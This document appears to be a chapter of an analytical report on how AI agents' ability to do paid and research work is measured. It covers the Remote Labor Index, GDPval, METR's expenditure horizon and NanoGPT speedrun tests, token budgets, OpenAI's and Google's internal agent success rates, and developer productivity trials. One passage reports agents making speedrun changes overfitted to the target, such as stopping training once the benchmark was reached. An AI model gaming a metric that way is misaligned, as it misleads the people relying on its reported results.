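For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected freelance projects, most of which clients had already paid for. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work, and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. They added projects from professionals who had published their work online. They then removed projects that were incomplete, needed contact with the client or could not be displayed in a web browser, which left 240.

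Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered. One client wanted five short 3D animations showing off a pair of earbuds. Another wanted three designs for a bathroom and six furniture layouts for an apartment, based on a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

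Evaluators judge whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional left out something minor, the AI is not penalized for leaving it out too. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, similar to the rubric in Epoch AI's workplace test. They found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, so evaluators now judge the work as a whole. Unlike GDPval's graders, these evaluators know which work is the professional's because they use it as the reference.

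The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but the higher rate doesn't show that their judgments were more reliable, because chance agreement is high when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also ran more informative checks. They rechecked every success, and two of them regraded 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. But with a sample of 50, the evaluators could still have wrongly failed up to 5.8% of projects. That error rate is small for most purposes, but it is more than twice the best agent's score at the time. The study shows that agents failed at the great majority of this work, but it can't distinguish a true success rate of 2.5% from one of 5%.

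### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent in October 2025 was Manus, which completed six of the 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper work. The table shows how the best score rose after that. The percentages for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the project counts are calculated from them.

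| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

Human evaluators produced the scores up to Fable 5. The Decoder earlier reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 graded projects. The latest score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which doesn't name the graders. It also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, so the best score roughly doubled with a single release.

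With 240 projects, a model with a true rate of 41% could score anywhere from about 35% to 48% by chance. The rise since 2025 is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but small gaps between models could be. In July 2026, for example, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, a difference of five projects.

Better working conditions explain some of the early rise. In 2025, agents could spend at most $30 on a project, and some had a one-hour limit. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a setup for the July 2026 models with up to 24 hours per project, higher budgets and more than 30 professional programs for design, video and sound. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The older scores come from the older setup, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the models themselves.

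### Typical failures

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from about 400 evaluations in 2025. A piece of work could have more than one problem:

| Problem | Share of AI work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Many of these failures were obvious. A client who asked for an eight-minute video got one that lasted eight seconds, and a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. Agents often couldn't tell that something was wrong, particularly when checking the work meant playing a game or looking around a 3D model. They succeeded mainly at making sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports, and coding interactive charts.

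By July 2026, some faults in AI work took longer to spot. When asked to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone, Fable 5 produced a convincing picture and a much better 3D model than earlier AIs had, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety gives three examples of Fable 5's work, including the ring, and judges that a client would not have accepted any of them as finished work.

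These models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased, so the Center concluded that it couldn't calculate meaningful time horizons. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they could produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

### Why the two tests disagreed in 2025

GPT-5 took both tests, so its scores offer a fairer comparison than the best score on each.

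| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Professionals' own jobs | Mostly paid freelance projects |
| Common formats | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, graphics, audio |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Judges know which work is AI's | No, though style can reveal it | Yes |
| Average time per judgment | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| What judges decide | Which work is better | Whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good |
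| GPT-5's score | 39% | 1.7% |

Differences in the kind of work probably explain most of the gap. Language models are strongest at text, and many of GDPval's tasks end in a written document. Mazeika and colleagues aimed to cover the rest of the freelance market, much of which involves pictures, sound and 3D objects. They also left out content writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects.

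In the 2026 results, agents did no worse on the index's longer projects, so shortening the projects without changing their format might not have helped much. GDPval's win rates, however, fall as tasks get longer, and the index's projects are more than twice as long as GDPval's tasks. Long projects may still have hurt the weaker agents of 2025, but those agents completed too few projects of any length to tell.

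Both tests supply more context than many workers get. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified, and the index's researchers checked that every brief was complete. To see how much this helps, OpenAI cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to infer the missing context. Because both tests provide this context, it can't explain much of the gap between their scores, but it makes both scores higher than they would be in an ordinary office.

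The index's instructions also required agents to deliver finished work in a single attempt without asking questions, whereas a freelancer can usually show a client a draft and revise it. This restriction probably hurts results more on an animation than on a memo, because an agent that can't judge its own video has no one to point out the faults. The Center for AI Safety found that adding the critic agent improved results, which supports this explanation.

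The two tests also use different standards. GDPval's is relative, so the AI can win with poor work or lose with good work, depending on the quality of the professional's. The index adds an absolute requirement, that a client would accept the result. Most of the work that lost on GDPval was still usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% of them unfit for use. If that holds for all its losses, an employer could have used about 82% of GPT-5's work, although only 39% won or tied. Judging GDPval by usefulness alone would therefore have widened the gap between the two tests.

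### Objections to the task selection

Both tests leave out a lot of real work. GDPval has no tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. Its public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks on the Labor Department's list, or 14%. The index excludes teamwork and any work that requires contact with a client, such as tutoring. A model that scored 100% on either test could still be unable to do most people's jobs.

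Patwardhan and colleagues reply that GDPval is a first version and that experts gave its public tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represent the occupation. That rating is good evidence that the tasks resemble real ones, but an employer would need to know whether they make up most of the working week, which the rating doesn't show.

The index has the opposite problem, because leaving out writing lowers its scores. Mazeika and colleagues say they excluded whole categories and never dropped an individual project because a model had solved it. This prevents the worst kind of selection, but the exclusion still lowers scores. Suppose writing would have made up a tenth of the projects, and agents could have done half of those. The best score in October 2025 would then have been about 7% instead of 2.5%, still far below GDPval's figure.

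### Do judges reward polish?

GDPval's graders consider style and layout as well as accuracy, so a well-formatted report with a wrong number might beat an accurate but plain one. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, and Claude scored higher overall. OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points by prompting it to check its work and page layouts. Without that prompt, more than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares.

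Clients do care about presentation, and a report full of black squares isn't ready to send. Graders also had to justify their choices, and their most common complaint was missed instructions. Still, a five-point rise in the score may come entirely from better formatting, so an accountant who needs correct totals should look at how often a model makes errors.

Polished work with hidden flaws could become a bigger problem for the Remote Labor Index as models improve. In 2025 evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each project and could stop as soon as they found a serious flaw. That was usually enough to catch a truncated video, but the ring's crude prongs were harder to see. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement among evaluators to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

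### Rare but serious mistakes

A win rate counts every loss equally, so a slightly dull report counts as much as a recommendation to commit fraud. Experts who rated GPT-5's losses on GDPval called about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly one in 55 pieces of its work was catastrophic.

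A professional who spends 404 minutes on each task would need about 370 hours to do 55 of them. An employer who used GPT-5's work instead, without checking it, would save those hours but could expect one catastrophic mistake. The saving might be worth the risk for a marketing plan, but one wrong diagnosis could cost a hospital far more than 370 hours' pay.

The usual solution is to have someone review the work, and Patwardhan and colleagues include review time in their estimates of how much time AI could save. But they acknowledge that those estimates don't account for catastrophic mistakes, which a reviewer may miss. People make such mistakes too, and the study doesn't establish whether GPT-5 made more of them, because the experts rated the severity of only the AI's failures, not the professionals'.

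## Comparing people and AI at equal time or equal cost

How well an AI does against a professional also depends on how much each may spend. Suppose a company wants a program to run faster. An engineer makes it 2% faster for every $100 of work. An agent makes it 10% faster for the first $100, but only another 2% faster for the next $900. The agent is ahead by 10% to 2% when each spends $100, but the engineer is ahead by 20% to 12% when each spends $1,000. A test at only one of these budgets would miss this reversal.

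METR (2026) therefore describes people and agents with curves of score against spending. If an agent's curve soon levels off, one score at a large budget is enough. METR aims for this in its time-horizon tests by setting token limits so high that more tokens should hardly help. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score understates what the agent could do with more money. METR also says that people and agents should both know their budget in advance, since anyone would plan a week's work differently from a day's.

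### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, from 2024, was an early comparison of this kind. Its seven research engineering tasks are open-ended and scored, so researchers can compare people and agents after any amount of time. One task is to build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation, and another is to turn GPT-2 into a useful chatbot.

Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) used their benchmark, RE-Bench, to compare 61 human experts with agents running models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

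Each expert worked for only eight hours, so the 32 hours were spread over several attempts. Agents could also split their time into several runs and keep the best result. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, this significantly improved the agents' performance relative to people, though not to the level of the top experts. One engineer working for 32 hours could build on earlier progress, so the comparison may understate what people can do in that time.

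Later models have done much better on these tasks. In METR's time-horizon tests, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always passed tasks that Opus 4.5 had often failed. But a model passes if it matches the experts' average score after about eight hours, so these results don't show whether experts would still lead after 32 hours. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 have the same limitation, because they compare the model with what a person achieved in a set time, such as eight or 40 hours.

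### The expenditure horizon

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) turns the point where the curves cross into a measure of AI ability. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person achieve the same improvement. If *s*ₐ(*x*) is the agent's score after spending *x* dollars and *s*ₕ(*x*) is the person's, the horizon is the largest *x* for which

*s*ₐ(*x*) ≥ *s*ₕ(*x*)

In the example above, if the agent's extra 2% comes at a steady rate, the curves cross at $550, where both have made the program 11% faster. The budget can include the cost of experiments as well as wages and tokens, which matters in AI research, where experiments are expensive. The method also uses the whole score instead of just pass or fail, so it can detect a difference between two models with fewer runs.

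Two runs of an agent may not beat a person at $2,000, even if one run beats a person at $1,000. METR compares this to picking apples. The agent quickly picks all the apples it can reach, leaving none for a second run, while a person works more slowly but can reach higher. For the same reason, an agent will find less to improve in a program that other agents have already worked on.

The expenditure horizon differs from the amount of money an agent saves. In the example, the horizon is $550, but the saving is $400. The company should stop the agent after spending $100 and hand over to the engineer, who would have needed $500 to make the same 10% improvement.

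The measure also stops working once an agent beats people at every budget, because the curves no longer cross. In that case, METR suggests comparing how much each costs to reach the same score. If a person costs $2,500 and an agent costs $500, the agent is five times as cost-effective.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Recent progress has come in many small steps, which makes it easier to estimate how much improvement a given amount of work produces.

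METR gave each of six models a run of up to five days and a budget of up to $10,000, including the cost of the graphics chips. The models started from a record set in March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every apparent improvement more than 40 times. The gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so both had a horizon of $0. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300.

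Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, cutting the training time by about 1.5%. METR estimates that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labor, for each 1% cut, so a person would have cost about $3,750 for the same improvement. An agent that spent the full $10,000 would have cost much more than that.

In most runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, partly because the agents had continuous use of 32 chips. METR expects that a better setup would cost less but probably wouldn't lead to larger improvements. If so, Opus 4.8's horizon could not rise above $3,750, however cheap its runs became.

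The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some changes were too closely fitted to the target, such as one that stopped training as soon as the model reached it. But the maintainer liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by studying where the training time went.

METR tested only agents working alone, so the results don't show how much agents could help a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* also points out that the newest generation of models could change the results.

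### What a 1% speedup costs a person

METR's estimate that a 1% speedup costs $2,500 in labor is very uncertain. Two leading contributors told METR how long they had spent on six records. They reported 142 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind each record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, but those for the six records were more than a third below the times the contributors reported, so METR multiplied the model's results by 1.58. This gave 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

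The 95% interval for that correction is 1.07 to 2.62, which implies a human cost of about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1% speedup. Individual records varied far more. One took a contributor five hours and gave a 1.3% speedup, while another took 16 hours and gave 0.3%.

Counting the time spent on abandoned ideas greatly increases the estimated cost of a speedup. One 0.7% speedup took 25 hours, about 20 of which were spent exploring ideas that mostly didn't work. The cost is about $1,100 per 1% if only the other five hours are counted, and about $5,400 if all 25 are.

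METR's estimate includes the failed attempts that contributors remembered for each record, but not their general thinking about the contest. An appendix puts that thinking at about 500 hours over a year for one contributor with 18 records, or 28 hours per record. This is more than the 24-hour average the two contributors reported for the six records, so including it could more than double the estimated human time. But elsewhere METR describes the same kind of thinking as taking only several days. The estimate also leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the ideas.

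METR recalculated the horizons of the two best models with a lower and a higher human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizons are very sensitive to this assumption. Cutting the human cost from $2,500 to $1,000 divides Opus 4.8's horizon by more than 27. METR describes the ranking of the models as roughly stable, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lowest cost. The $14,400 figure also exceeds METR's $10,000 limit for a run, so it assumes that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more beyond that limit.

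Including most of what METR left out would raise the human cost and therefore lengthen the horizons. METR also left out contributors' spending on graphics chips, but this was about $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records, which is small compared with the value of their time.

### Do horizons grow because runs cost more?

METR's time horizons don't hold spending constant, so newer models may complete longer tasks partly because more money is spent running them. On AXRP, Filan asked what would happen if costs rose along with task length. AI might then be able to do a month's work but cost more than hiring a person for the month.

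The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI runs might become more expensive. The model may be completing longer tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person. Or it may be using more computing power relative to the human cost of the same task, and only this makes AI less competitive with people.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that bigger budgets explain only part of the growth in time horizons. It estimated that time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, even with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A fixed number of tokens isn't a fixed cost, however, because prices differ between models.

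However, bigger budgets make horizons longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the 80% horizon of the best models from about two hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the past year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. A low limit can therefore understate progress, because agents run out of tokens first on the longest tasks. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

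### The cost of AI against human wages

In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimated what agents cost to do work that would take a person an hour. Ord used a METR chart of time horizons at different levels of spending, and divided the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. The same chart put the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour.

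| Agent | Lower cost per human hour | Cost per human hour on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its cheapest | $13 as its horizon levels off |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its cheapest | $350 on 90-minute tasks |

Agents were therefore much cheaper than people on some tasks, but could cost as much or more near the limit of their ability. They also fail about half the time at that limit. The average cost of a success is

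cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success

For GPT-5, a two-hour task would cost $240 per attempt and $480 per success, compared with $240 for the engineer.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour of human work, and took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. The evidence is weak because it comes from a few models on one chart, and Ord didn't plot the costs against release dates. METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and Ord thought the estimates might be several times too high. If so, GPT-5 and o3 could cost much less than an engineer.

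Other figures suggest that AI is much cheaper. Rein said in September 2025 that METR's runs on longer tasks cost no more than a tenth of what a skilled person would be paid, though he didn't know the exact costs. AISI reported that its runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $120 an hour, a 14-hour task would cost $1,680 in wages, more than 28 times the cost of the most expensive run. But AISI's tasks are narrow cybersecurity problems with easily checked answers, so the difference could be much smaller for other work.

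AISI also found that the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person, at least in software and cybersecurity. If that holds and token prices don't change, the AI's cost per hour of human work should stay about the same as tasks get longer. But AISI looked at the cheapest successful run on each task, so typical runs cost more. Its rough figures, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, suggest that token use rises faster than human time.

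Even if the first model to complete a long task is expensive, the price may soon fall. METR cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a given level of AI ability becomes much cheaper over time, although the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. Companies might therefore adopt AI for a task some time after METR's time horizons first reach the task's length.

None of these figures includes the cost of checking the AI's work. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on issues from METR's own code, the maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review each attempt. If an agent needs two attempts at a fix that a maintainer could make in five minutes, reviewing both could take longer than making the fix, even if the agent costs nothing. Easy fixes were usually quicker to review than this average, though, and checking is a much smaller share of a job that would take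 a person all day.

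## Success on real work inside companies

OpenAI and Google can study agents without building test tasks, because their own researchers give agents work every day. Both companies have begun to publish how often the agents succeed. Agents finish much less of this work than you would expect from their time horizons on test tasks.

### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI takes its tasks from records of how its research staff, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, use coding agents. The records cover most of their agent use. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

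Leaving out uncertain outcomes could substantially change the measured success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 46% of the tasks with a clear outcome, and a fifth of all tasks have no clear outcome. The true success rate could be anywhere from 37%, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded. Small samples would add uncertainty. With only 50 sessions, a rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, although OpenAI's samples may be much larger than its minimum.

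OpenAI changed its method for the November report, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and counted only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. OpenAI gives these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents finish many more tasks when someone helps them. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed someone to intervene at least once. If that was still true in October, researchers and agents together finished more than 70% of tasks of that length.

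This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could meet that definition and still fail most day-long tasks when working alone.

### Success by kind of work

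Success rates vary more between kinds of work than between the two task lengths. The table adds figures for communication, analysis and research infrastructure from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The figures for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments come from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

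| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models | 25% |

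Some of this spread may reflect task length, if checking on a training run usually takes a person less time than writing serving code. But building software is near the bottom, which is surprising because METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks. An agent working on OpenAI's serving code has to fit its changes into a large existing system, which agents also found difficult when METR tested them on its own code.

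Because success rates differ so much between kinds of work, the overall rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers give them more of the work they are good at. OpenAI warns that this may have happened. Its September report described notable growth since January in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates.

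Only a very large shift in the mix of tasks would explain the whole rise, though. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 80% on monitoring tasks and 20% on everything else. For the overall rate to go from 23% to 46%, monitoring would have to grow from 5% of tasks to 43%. Agents have therefore probably improved as well, but the published figures don't show by how much. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

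A success rate on delegated tasks also doesn't show how much of a company's work AI does. If OpenAI's researchers delegated only a tenth of their work and agents succeeded at 46% of that tenth, agents would do less than 5% of the total. Anthropic tried to measure AI's share directly and estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would need, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

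### Google's findings

Google published a similar chart of success by task length in its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but was not significantly speeding up the whole process.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

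Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the companies' data with time horizons. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the raw data to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

Naam then estimated what METR's 80% horizons would be for comparable models, using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying Naam's ratios by the internal horizons gives the approximate figures in the last row:

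| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on internal work | 9 min | 16 min |
| Ratio of benchmark horizon to internal horizon | 41 | 33 |
| 80% horizon inferred from benchmarks | 6 h | 9 h |

Naam accepts that METR's chart may be right about METR's own tasks, but argues that it badly misleads people about what AI can do on real research and how fast it is improving. The comparison seriously challenges anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of job an agent can do in a company. But the two sides of each ratio differ in several ways besides how realistic the work is.

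Naam used inferred horizons instead of measured ones, but this difference probably explains little of the gap. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by early 2026, about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is still 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The models OpenAI used in October were newer, so a measured horizon for them might have been longer.

### Whose time counts

The speed of the person in the comparison could explain much more. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while an estimate of how long a task would take at OpenAI may assume a researcher who already knows the code. Naam acknowledges that people who know the code might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce the ratios to about three for OpenAI and four for Google.

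The few direct comparisons suggest a similar correction. On the four issues in METR's code that both groups fixed, outside contractors took about 80 minutes longer than maintainers on average, and the gap was similar for each issue. Adding 80 minutes to the internal horizons gives 96 minutes for OpenAI and 89 for Google. The benchmark horizons would then be between four and six times as long as the adjusted internal ones, instead of 33 and 41 times as long.

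This correction is right only if the companies' estimates describe people who know the project well. OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take. If the estimates assumed an ordinary engineer, they would already include some of the extra time, and the gap would be larger than four to six times.

The estimates could also be wrong, since neither side of the comparison timed the companies' tasks. ErnestScribbler considered an error of a factor of 2.3 in METR's human times. An error of that size could turn Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI into 14 or 76.

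### Why 80% gives a larger gap than 50%

OpenAI's published rates also allow a rough comparison at 50% success. METR's success curve has two adjustable numbers, so two success rates are enough to draw one. Placing the tasks in the middle of each length band, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

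The 50% horizon for October falls within the range of the data. METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which is at least seven times the October figure. The 80% horizons from the same two sets of data differ by a factor of 15.

The 80% horizons are much less reliable, because they come from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper, and the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16 even though the agents had done worse. The match with Naam's adjusted figure of 16 minutes may therefore be a coincidence.

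Impossible requests and grading mistakes also affect an 80% horizon more than a 50% horizon. Suppose one request in ten always counts as a failure, because the researcher asked for something impossible or the classifier grades it wrongly. The agent then has to succeed on 89% of the remaining requests to reach 80% overall. With the October curve, this would shorten the 80% horizon by almost two-thirds and the 50% horizon by less than a third. METR removes broken and confusing tasks from its suite, so this problem lowers the companies' results more than METR's.

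There is a case for counting failures caused by unclear requests, because employers have to deal with such requests and researchers lose time when a vague one gets them the wrong thing, whoever is to blame. But results that include these failures reflect the whole working arrangement, including how well people write instructions. Naam was right to adjust for them when comparing the results with METR's. However, Naam describes such an adjustment only for OpenAI, so the Google and OpenAI horizons may not be comparable with each other.

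Small differences between horizons this short may not mean much. Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes in METR's suite were almost equally hard for AI, and both of Naam's internal horizons fall in that range. If company work has the same pattern, a difference of a few percentage points in success rate could separate a nine-minute horizon from a 16-minute one. But this pattern can't explain the gap with benchmarks, because most of that gap lies above 30 minutes.

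Naam also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. The rough curves above also show slow growth in the 80% horizon, which rose by only about a quarter from March to October. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same period, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months, and some of the growth may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated. Still, agents improved considerably on tasks of several hours, which a chart of 80% horizons would hardly show.

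### How METR's position compares

METR doesn't appear to have replied to Naam, whose essay came out on the same day as METR's November update. Naam credits METR with understanding how benchmarks differ from real work and with trying to improve its tests.

In its January 2026 note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. When it introduced the expenditure horizon in July, METR (2026) said that agents might find good solutions to "textbook" or "toy" research problems without being able to improve the highly optimized methods that leading companies use.

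METR and Naam agree that a horizon on test tasks doesn't carry over directly to AI research. They disagree more about how useful the trend is. METR defends its chart partly by arguing that if the gap between test tasks and real work is roughly constant, the doubling time is the same for both. OpenAI's data are among the first that could test whether the gap is constant, but they cover only a few months, during which both the method and the mix of tasks changed.

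### METR's trial with experienced developers

A success rate, even on real work, doesn't show whether AI saves anyone time. METR tested whether it does in a randomized trial published in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 issues they planned to work on, most of which they expected to take up to a few hours. For each issue, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

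Developers took 19% longer on the issues where they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, because agents have improved so much since early 2025. It remains good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

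METR began a larger version of its first trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. In it, 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

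METR thought these figures were probably too low, because developers increasingly didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part.

The missing tasks can greatly reduce the measured benefit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving on the other seven is 14%.

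OpenAI's researchers can give agents the tasks they expect them to do well, which makes the agents' success rates higher than they would be on a random sample of the company's work. Task selection had the opposite effect in METR's trial, where developers held back tasks they expected AI to do well, making AI look less useful.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data provided only very weak evidence of how much. Researchers still lack a good replacement for this kind of study. In July 2026 METR said it was very difficult to run an experiment that accurately compared researchers' productivity with and without AI.

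### Completing a task and saving time

An agent with a long time horizon can still slow a person down, because time horizons are based on how long tasks take someone new to the project. The time an agent saves depends instead on how long the task would take the person whose job it is, and on how much work it takes to use the agent.

Take a task that would take a newcomer four hours and an experienced maintainer one hour. The agent has a 50% chance of success, and either person spends 40 minutes writing instructions, waiting and checking the result. If the agent fails, they do the whole task by hand:

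| | Time without AI | Average time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 4 h | 2 h 40 min | 33% less |
| Maintainer | 1 h | 1 h 10 min | 17% more |

METR would call this a four-hour task, so the agent's success on it is evidence for a four-hour time horizon. But the agent saves the newcomer 80 minutes, while the maintainer loses ten minutes by using it. The newcomer might need longer to check the work and so save less time. A maintainer could often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again.

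The developers in METR's first trial stood to gain least from AI because they knew their projects well and the projects' high standards meant that AI code needed careful checking. In METR's 2025 study of similar issues, even AI code that passed every test needed more work from a person, and automatic scoring does not measure that work.

Working on something else while the agent runs can turn a loss of time into a saving. If the maintainer spent 15 of the 40 minutes waiting and used them for another task, the agent would save five minutes instead of adding ten. Working this way is now common at OpenAI, where by October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak. METR found that it couldn't reliably time developers who worked this way, because they had several tasks in progress at once.

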